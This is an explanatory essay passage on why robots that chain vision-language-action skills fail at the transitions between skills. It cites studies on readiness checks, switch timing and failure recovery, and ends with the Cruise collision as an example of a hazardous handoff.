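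The most direct test, reported in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), had a less favorable result. It compared a robot's performance on the same household skills alone and in sequence. When each skill began from a clean situation saved from a human demonstration, the robot picked things up in 28 of 29 attempts, opened doors in 7 of 7, and reached the right place in 27 of 35. Across all skills tested, it succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts (86.5%). When the skills were chained into ten chores of 4 to 26 steps, the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the steps over 30 runs.

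Long chains fail often even if the joins are harmless, so the two figures need a fair comparison. If each step succeeds with probability p and the first failure ends the chore, the robot completes an average share of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(p+p^2+\dots+p^n\right)$$

of its n steps. With p at 0.865, the average over the ten chores is about 45%. The real robot did less than half as well, although it was allowed to retry. The comparison is rough, because the samples are small, the chores use the skills in different proportions, and a person scored the chained runs against one reference plan. But it suggests that much of the loss arose at the joins.

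A robot can complete one skill but end up in a position where the next one fails. It may stop where it can see a can but not reach it, or open a door that then blocks its view of the next object. Rui and colleagues made one of these transitions stricter by requiring the target to be within arm's reach before the robot started the next skill. The system then detected 12 more cases in which the robot was not ready, made 25 more attempts to reposition it, and recovered a task that involved turning on a radio. Most failures remained, because the robot often could not get from its untidy situation to a good starting position.

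Engineers can therefore specify and improve joins. Rui and colleagues propose adding a second condition to each step, which requires the situation to suit the next skill. Because the condition depends only on the next skill, nine skills would need nine templates, not one for each of the 81 ordered pairs. Other researchers have improved the timing. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) trains a model to decide when one skill has ended and the next should begin. Giving the model six images instead of one raised the share of on-time switches from 77.0% to 96.6%. If the errors are independent, a robot doing a chore with 12 joins would make every switch on time in 66% of runs instead of 4%.

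Robots can also get better at recovering after they fit parts together badly. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes a robot that makes pour-over coffee. If one edge of the filter holder slips below the rim of the cup, pushing down again can wedge it, so the robot has to lift the holder, realign it and lower it again. By trying again, the original controller recovered from 14 of 100 failures at one such step and 8 of 100 at another. With an added component that uses the history of the failed attempt, it recovered from 94 and 82.

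These gains are a reason to divide work into subtasks, provided that someone specifies the transitions between them as carefully as the subtasks themselves. Factories already manage these transitions with clamps and feeders, which keep one station's errors from reaching the next. A household robot has to restore a good starting position for the next subtask by itself, in a room that people are using.

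Readiness conditions cover only what the next piece of the task needs. Once the vegetables are sliced, no step in making lunch requires the chopping board to be off the floor, so a robot can drop it and pass every check. Somebody has to state such requirements for the whole run, which brings back the problem of listing everything that matters. The Cruise collision involved a more dangerous transition. Stopping and pulling over were both reasonable maneuvers, but the harm came from pulling over after the car had stopped with a person underneath it. A check between the two maneuvers would have had to establish that the space beneath the car was empty, using a system that had already failed to locate her.
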